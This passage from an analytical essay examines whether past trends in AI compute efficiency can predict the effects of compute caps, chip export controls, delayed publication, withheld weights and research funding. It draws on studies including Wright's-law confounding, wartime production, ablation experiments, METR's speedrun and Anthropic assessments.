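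Wright's law may seem to solve the problem because it relates cost to production instead of time. But suppose that cumulative production Q grows at rate g while cost C falls at rate d:

Q = Q₀ × e^(gt) and C = C₀ × e^(−dt)

The first equation gives t = ln(Q/Q₀)/g. Putting this into the second gives

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−d/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of −d/g. As Sahal pointed out in 1979, it follows without assuming that production lowers the cost. Any two steady exponentials produce such a line. The balance of a savings account that grows 5% a year would fit the price of AI just as well, but emptying the account wouldn't make AI more expensive.

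The economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 what this does to estimates. Since d = a + bg, the fitted slope is

d/g = b + a/g

Reading the slope as the effect of production overstates that effect by *a/g*. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) reports Nordhaus's estimate from US data that *a* is typically about 0.01 per year. For solar panels, whose cumulative production grew by 0.318 log points per year, this would add only 0.03 to the slope. For a product whose output grows 2% per year, it would add 0.5, which could be most of the slope. AI compute grows much faster than either, but *a* may also be far larger for AI.

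### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability level falls by a factor of 3 each year, while developers' compute grows by a factor of 4. A policy then cuts that growth to a factor of 2 each year, which halves g. The table shows what happens to efficiency under three explanations of the past trend.

| Cause of past progress | Yearly gain before the policy | Yearly gain after it | Gain over three years | Years until a hundredfold gain |
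|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it would have come anyway (b = 0) | 3× | 3× | 27× | 4.2 |
| Half and half | 3× | 2.3× | 12× | 5.6 |
| All of it came from compute growth (a = 0) | 3× | 1.7× | 5.2× | 8.4 |

Before the policy, a forecaster in any of these worlds would have fitted the same trend to the same data and predicted every year correctly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would follow if the last row were true. They assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. They measure an AI's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending plans imply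 that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which in the model delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

Part of the model was tested on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted. But all the models in a family use the same algorithms, so the test can't show whether more compute leads to better algorithms. The forecast delay depends heavily on the untested assumption that it does.

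Tadepalli uses a ratio of growth rates to study whether AI research could keep accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. One condition in the model is that each doubling of research effort at least doubles efficiency. Tadepalli divides the yearly growth of efficiency, 0.92 log points, by that of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. This is again the ratio d/g. If as little as 0.07 of the 0.92 would have come without more staff, the true response to research effort would be below 1.

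Tadepalli acknowledges that compute also grew over the period and that the field needs better data on how efficiency responds to research, but still advises policymakers who want to slow AI to consider targeting efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that cutting the ratio by about 6% would rule out such an acceleration in the model. The evidence for the ratio is much too weak to support a figure that precise.

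### How a limit on training compute erodes

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a system in which states ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. As methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, so regulators must keep lowering the threshold to block it. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. At 60×, the threshold would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP over the same period.

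Monitoring also gets harder as the compute needed for a capability falls. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s can do about 10²³ FLOP in a year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only that much after 4.2 years if the requirement fell 3× a year, or after 1.1 years if it fell 60× a year. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

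These calculations use rates from years without a limit, but the limit itself could slow the erosion. If all past progress came from compute growth and the limit halved that growth, regulators would have to lower the limit only to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after two years.

A ban on larger runs could also remove gains that appear only at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. Measured efficiency therefore rose fourfold when the run was 30 times larger, with no new invention. If compute grew 4× a year, this effect alone would look like progress of 1.8× a year, and that progress would stop if training runs stopped growing. But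 these runs were tiny compared with 10²⁵ FLOP, so nobody knows how large the effect would be near the limit.

A limit on each training run doesn't limit a developer's total compute. A company that had planned a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could instead use the same chips for thousands of small experiments, some of which might reveal how to train equally capable models with less compute.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each of 36 algorithmic innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

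The count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. It also treats all innovations as equally important, although a few may account for most of the gain. The compute used in such experiments has been growing about 2.5× a year, so a cap that would have blocked half of past innovations might block a larger share of future ones.

Barnett also warns that scarcity could push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small training runs. These methods weaken a limit fastest. If this shift raised progress from 3× to 5× a year, regulators would have to lower the limit to 4 × 10²³ after two years, well below what the old trend implies.

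*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that a developer with restricted hardware can still get close to the frontier. The restrictions didn't stop DeepSeek, but they may have slowed it down or led it to work harder on efficiency. We can't tell which from its success, because nobody observed what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

### Why changes in growth may not settle the question

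Growth rates sometimes change, so a forecaster could wait for a year in which compute grew slowly and see whether efficiency gains also slowed. The comparison works only if nothing else that affects efficiency changed along with compute growth.

Progress that accompanies growth in compute often has another cause, because money, talent and public attention tend to arrive together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff 2.3×. If investors lost interest, both would grow more slowly, and efficiency gains would probably slow too. That slowdown wouldn't show what an export control would do, because an export control would take away chips but leave the researchers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth alone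 would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% if staff growth halved too. But this small difference depends on their estimate of how much staff contribute.

Causation can also run from price to production. When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it and investors pay for more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that paid use on OpenRouter grew 25-fold in a year as prices fell. If use kept growing 25× a year and the price of reaching a fixed score kept falling 13×, fitting Wright's law would give a 42% price cut for each doubling of use. But if the falling price had caused all the growth in use, limiting use wouldn't slow the price decline at all.

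Tom's Hardware calls the surge an example of the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology increases total use of a resource because people use the technology so much more. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that it is just above one in the short run. Suppose it is 1.1 and a new method cuts both the compute per token and the price tenfold. Token use would then rise 12.6-fold and total compute by 26%. Demirer and colleagues therefore see limited scope for a Jevons effect.

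*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, found an even weaker relationship. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But expensive models are often better, which helps explain why people keep paying for them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how use would change if one model got cheaper.

Neither figure rules out a larger response over several years, since companies need time to build products around cheaper AI. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which lower costs make new uses of AI agents worthwhile, and the extra demand leads engineers to find further savings. Price and use then affect each other, and a single fitted line mixes the two effects.

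People also change their plans in response to the policy itself. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that, for this reason, relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. In an AI example from Barnett's 2026 paper, states that expect a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips before it starts. If they bought two years' worth of chips in the final year, the growth of compute would jump just before the ban and collapse just after it. Someone who compared the two years would attribute the whole drop to the ban, even though the early purchases caused part of it.

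Comparing developers who face a restriction with developers who don't is difficult because the two groups learn from each other. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI often draws on academic research and that language models use a technique inspired by work on image recognition. Suppose the United States capped compute and China didn't. If Chinese developers relied on American methods, they would slow down too, and the gap between the two countries would understate the damage to progress. American developers might also keep improving by copying Chinese open-weight models. The cap would then seem to have little effect, but a worldwide cap might have a large one because there would be no uncapped developers to copy.

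Finally, developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, so the models that researchers measure aren't a random sample. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could bias the historical estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that training efficiency improves about 3× a year. If developers with better methods need less data, the models trained on the most data will tend to have worse methods. Extra data will then look less useful than it is, and the estimate will overstate how much of the improvement is due to the passage of time.

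Experiments that kept the methods constant found that data had a much stronger effect, with an exponent of 0.37 compared with about 0.04 in the historical estimate. Taken at face value, this would mean that the historical estimate overstates the logarithmic rate of progress about ninefold, and that the true rate is closer to 1.13× a year than 3×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The estimate would instead understate progress if the developers with the best methods used the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

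Epoch AI accepts that the objection could be serious but still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year. One reason is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, although both took the same amount of compute to train. Epoch AI says this suggests progress of 2× to 5× a year. Still, a forecaster who is unsure of d is even less likely to divide it correctly into a and b.

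### What a trend is still good for

Lafond and colleagues think Wright's law can help with policy, but only if production really causes the cost to fall.

A forecast of business as usual can serve as a baseline even if nobody knows what causes the trend. If a government introduces a cap, researchers can compare the outcome with the forecast. This works only if nothing else important changes at the same time, people haven't reacted to the cap before it starts, and the effect is larger than the forecast's normal error. If a cap reduced the three-year fall in price from the 2,000-fold forecast earlier to 300-fold, the result would still be well inside the 80% interval, which starts at 88-fold. A researcher with only this price series couldn't tell the cap's effect from ordinary forecast error.

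A trend can also bound an effect. If neither a nor b is negative, b must lie between zero and d/g, so the Wright's-law slope is the most that production could have contributed. In the two-worlds example, the efficiency gain over three years would be between 5.2× and 27×. By the same reasoning, regulators could lower a training limit from 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP over two years, which would be strict enough whichever explanation of past progress was right.

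These bounds hold only if the policy changes g but not a or b. They fail if researchers respond to the limit by finding efficient methods faster, because a then rises. They also require that halving the growth of compute halves its contribution, which may not be true for a cut much larger than any in the data. When the trend is in prices, a can be negative. For example, a memory shortage can raise prices for reasons unrelated to how much AI anyone produces.

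The bounds are most reliable when simple arithmetic connects the policy to the cost. Suppose an export control doubles what a developer pays for each operation, so that a training run using the same methods costs twice as much. If training costs keep falling 4.2× a year, the developer can afford any given run about six months later than it could have without the control. The delay would be longer if the developer also had to give up experiments that would have improved its methods, and shorter if the higher price led it to use its chips more carefully.

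## Studies that try to measure effects

To separate the effect of compute or production from other causes of progress, researchers need one cause to change while the others stay the same. Occasionally an outside event, such as a war, brings this about. Researchers can also run an experiment, build a model of how research works, or ask experts what would have happened otherwise.

### Military production in the Second World War

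*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses US military production in the Second World War to estimate how much of the fall in unit costs came from growing production experience. This setting helps because falling prices usually attract buyers, but the government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because it needed them for the war.

The war was also useful because production rose and then fell. According to a summary from INET Oxford, a research institute, this kept production, cumulative production and time from all moving together. Two versions of a hypothetical factory show why that matters. In one, each doubling of cumulative output lowers the unit cost by 20%. In the other, the unit cost falls 22% every year, however much the factory makes.

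| Year | Output | Cumulative output | Fall in cost, experience only | Fall in cost, time only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | — | — |
| 2 | 400 | 500 | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 400 | 900 | 17% | 22% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 3% | 22% |

The cost falls 52% in total in both versions, but researchers can tell them apart by the timing, because most of the fall comes in the second year if experience drives it and the fall is even over time if it depends only on the passage of time.

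Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer credited about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend that didn't depend on production. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also found that the two contributed roughly similar amounts. If AI worked the same way, halving the growth of compute would slow efficiency gains from 3× to about 2.3× a year, as in the half-and-half case in the previous section.

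That condition is doubtful. Wartime factories made the same products thousands of times, whereas AI gets cheaper largely through research. The time trend also includes anything else that improved steadily during the war. The study measured the effect of a surge in demand, and a restriction may not have the opposite effect, because people don't forget what they have already learned. Plants improved their methods mostly when they were short of capacity, so a shortage of chips might push developers to find savings.

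### Chip export controls and DeepSeek

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare Chinese AI with what it would have been without the controls, and each obvious comparison has a flaw. Comparing Chinese developers before and after the rules would also capture the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months later and which raised spending on AI everywhere. Comparing them with American developers is difficult because the two groups learn from each other. Researchers could compare Chinese companies that had stockpiled chips with those that hadn't, but the companies with stockpiles probably already had more money and bigger plans.

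DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that US export controls failed than people often suggest. The company trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that the US didn't ban until a year later. The H800 does the arithmetic for AI as fast as the H100, but has slower links to other chips. V3 therefore shows how well good engineers can work around slow links, but is much weaker evidence of what they could do with far fewer chips or much older ones.

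Even a large delay could be hard to detect. Suppose DeepSeek could have used twice as much compute without the controls. If the compute needed for a given model falls 3× a year, having half as much delays that model by ln(2)/ln(3) years, or between seven and eight months. At 10× a year, the delay is a little under four months. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so the controls could have caused that entire lag without keeping R1 from looking like a major success.

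DeepSeek's efficiency doesn't show that a shortage of chips made it efficient. In the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft used compute more efficiently than DeepSeek, even though Microsoft could buy any chip it wanted. Microsoft probably had help from larger models, however.

### Removing innovations one at a time

An experiment avoids some of these problems because researchers decide what changes. In an ablation, they take a modern training method, replace one part with an older version and measure how much more compute the altered method needs to reach the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports ablations on small language models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues held the target loss fixed and varied parts such as the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

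These studies express each result as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach a given loss and a new one needs C/2, the gain is 2×.

Most changes produced gains of less than 2×. Together, the changes, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, produced a gain of 7.9×. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7×, so combining the results of separate studies can greatly exaggerate total progress. Even with generous allowances for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, the total was about 76×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

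Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9× at an easy target to 29× at a harder one. They extended the curves to about 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
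| Balancing model size and text by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Innovations that help equally at any scale | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both are worth more in larger runs.

A compute cap that stopped training runs from growing could also slow measured efficiency gains, because some of those gains may depend on growing compute. If a developer keeps using the same Transformer design while its compute grows 4.1× a year, its efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't improve at all compared with last year's Transformer. If this effect made up part of a measured trend of 3× a year, the cap would leave only 1.8× a year.

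A cap might also cause researchers to miss good ideas. A method that works well only in large runs looks unimpressive in small ones, so researchers may drop it. Barnett's finding that about half of past innovations needed little compute doesn't rule this out, because it covers the compute needed to first try an idea, not the compute needed to find out how valuable it is.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the curves extend to roughly a million times the compute of the smallest runs used to fit them. The 63% figure implies that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute to the power of about 0.35, so a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 126. If the exponent were a quarter smaller, the advantage would grow by a factor of only 37. The experiments also left out better training data and reinforcement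 learning, which have become more important since 2023.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the paper behind the 22,000× estimate, found contrary evidence. It tested equations in which newer methods gained more from extra compute or data, but the effect was negligible, so the final equation leaves it out. However, the largest models in such historical data are also mostly the newest, so the analysis may have attributed gains from scale to the passage of time. Training both designs at a much larger scale would settle the question better than another analysis of old models.

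### What a fixed sum buys in research

Governments and companies can also change how much they spend on research, and to predict the effect they need to know how much progress an extra dollar buys. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The target loss and the hardware (eight H100s) are fixed, so contestants change only the training method. METR reports that AI agents had set four of the records by April 2026.

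METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and used a language model to estimate how much work recent entries had taken. Both methods suggested that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. If this rate held, doubling the speed would take about 70 such steps and cost $175,000. METR was surprised that the cost per step hadn't risen since January 2025, because contestants usually find the easy improvements first.

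METR then gave six AI models the same task. Each started from the record of March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000, including the cost of experiments. METR looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they quickly find some improvements, but they fall behind on larger budgets as they run out of ideas.

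The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speedup of 1.2%, or about one second. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran the final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thinks the contest's organiser would have accepted only about 70% of them.

The human cost is very uncertain because contestants had to remember how long they had worked. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that most of that time went into ideas that failed. The $2,500 figure covers only labour, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so the comparison makes the agents look relatively expensive. METR argues that cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizons much because the agents' progress levelled off anyway.

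The comparison covers only tiny models and leaves out people who work with AI, probably the most common arrangement in real research. Gundlach warns in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the speedrun doesn't capture gains that grow with scale and that contestants sometimes exploit the benchmark. Still, the speedrun is some evidence that methods for small models are improving appreciably. METR says that, by some measures, contestants now train a model of this kind 700 times as efficiently as OpenAI trained GPT-2, which works out at about 2.4× a year.

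### Models of the research process

Researchers cannot rerun the past decade with half as many chips, so some model AI progress with equations and change one input. The results depend on the relationships they assume.

With estimates for OpenAI and growth rates in logarithms, the model of time horizons by Whitfill and colleagues comes down to:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experimental compute)

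The second term, the contribution of algorithms, is almost as large as the direct effect of bigger training runs. The table shows what happens if compute growth halves, starting from a time horizon that doubles every seven months. The last row uses the same equation but keeps algorithmic progress at its old rate.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Slowdown in growth of time horizon | New doubling time |
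|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 50% | 14 months |
| Experimental compute and research staff | About 45% | 13 months |
| Neither | 26% | 9 months |

Another assumption in the main model, that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, matters more for ambitious tasks. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed this factor to shrink, which fitted their two model families slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. In the main model, requiring AI to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time rather than 50% also lengthens the delay, from four years to seven.

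The model rules out AI speeding up AI research, because it assumes that more researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for a lack of experimental compute. Tadepalli assumes almost the opposite. In Tadepalli's model, the number of chips and human researchers stays constant while AI gradually takes over research tasks. Compute matters only for running the AI researchers, not for training or experiments.

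How far compute can replace people then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, researchers must do every task in fixed proportions, so any task that AI can't do holds up the rest. Tadepalli uses 0.61. The most that unlimited compute could multiply the output of a human research team is:

maximum gain = (1 / share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

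| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum gain, elasticity 0.3 | Maximum gain, elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 27× | 370× |

The elasticity greatly affects these ceilings but has less effect on whether progress could keep accelerating. It doesn't affect the efficiency ratio of 1.07, which has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's model also requires a similar ratio, for the range of tasks AI can do, to exceed 1. The central estimate of that ratio is 3.45, which would fall to 1.35 with an elasticity of zero, still above 1.

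Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The largest source of uncertainty in this result was how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

If a cap stopped compute from growing, time horizons would eventually stop growing under the first model, but progress could speed up under the second. Which prediction is right depends mainly on whether a large team of AI researchers could keep finding better methods without more compute for experiments. Experiments that gave similar research teams different amounts of compute would help to answer this.

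### What would have happened without GPT-3

Some interventions change what people know rather than what they can afford. In the study of GPT-3's spread, Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

This is an informed guess about a world that nobody saw. One input was how early GPT-3 had arrived. Cottier used three methods to estimate when experts would have expected a similar model:

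| Method | Expected date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 30% |
| Same trend, allowing for unusually large models | July 2020 | 50% |
| Remark by a researcher who trained such models | May 2021 | 20% |

The weighted average is April 2021, 11 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. But the first two methods differ by almost two years, so the average depends mostly on the weights. The interview evidence was also mixed. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that colleagues had already started scaling up language models, but that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push.

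If the six-month estimate is right, keeping GPT-3 completely secret would have delayed these two rivals by about six months. Delaying publication by three months could have slowed them by at most three months, and delaying it by two years by only about six, because they would have developed similar models on their own by then.

Delaying only the paper might have gained even less. Excitement about GPT-3 took off only when people began showing on Twitter what they could do with OpenAI's service, and Cottier couldn't tell whether rivals reacted to the paper, the excitement or inside information. OpenAI had already held the paper back for months. A company that wants to slow imitation would therefore also have to keep quiet about its results and its product, which would hurt its business considerably.

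Cottier's history also suggests roughly how withholding weights would have affected access. Before Meta shared OPT-175B in May 2022, almost nobody outside the developers' own teams had direct access to a model like GPT-3. The core teams whose size Cottier could estimate had 73 members in total. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (90% interval: 200 to 3,000) could qualify for access to OPT-175B in its first year.

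Meta's release of OPT-175B brought wider access forward by about two months, if BigScience, an international research collaboration, would still have published the similar BLOOM in July. BLOOM depended on a €3 million compute grant from French research agencies. Without that grant, outsiders would probably have waited longer for a model anyone could download. Cottier considered sponsored compute the most important factor in helping groups with little money approach GPT-3's capabilities.

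### AI research at Anthropic

A newer estimate concerns the effect of using AI to do AI research, which AI companies already do. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that share.

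If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. This is the number a policymaker would want, and the hardest to check.

The doubling comes from comparing how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison includes unreleased models, which The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

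METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This removes one rival explanation, but others remain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes the same difficulty with an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models. Developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell from the data which of these mattered.

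Employees report large effects, but their reports are poor evidence. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. If programmers write code 12 times as fast but still wait as long for experiments to finish, the next model may arrive only slightly sooner.

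Randomised experiments would be better, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, lower pay seems to have changed who took part, and the time records were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI now probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much.

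Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning about Anthropic because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

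If METR is right, a cap on the size of training runs might do little to slow this kind of progress. A limit on a company's total compute would slow it more, since AI agents need chips to do research and run experiments.

### The best evidence for each intervention

The table matches five interventions with the evidence that comes closest to measuring their effects.

| Intervention | Best available evidence | Suggested effect | Main weakness |
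|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Scaling experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*; the model by Whitfill and colleagues | Slower efficiency gains; halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by 26% to 50% | Extrapolation from tiny models; AI researchers might make up for missing compute |
| Export control | Calculation from lost compute | A given model arrives about 4 to 8 months later if a developer has half the compute | Nobody has seen Chinese AI since 2022 without the controls |
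| Delayed publication | Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 | At most about 6 months (1 to 18), and never more than the delay itself | One researcher's judgement about one model |
| Withheld weights | Release dates of OPT-175B and BLOOM | About 2 months if one developer withholds and another publishes | Doesn't show what happens if all developers withhold |
| Research funding | METR's speedrun study; the French grant for BLOOM | A 1% faster small training run for about $2,500 of labour; earlier access to an open model | Remembered working hours; very small models; a single grant |
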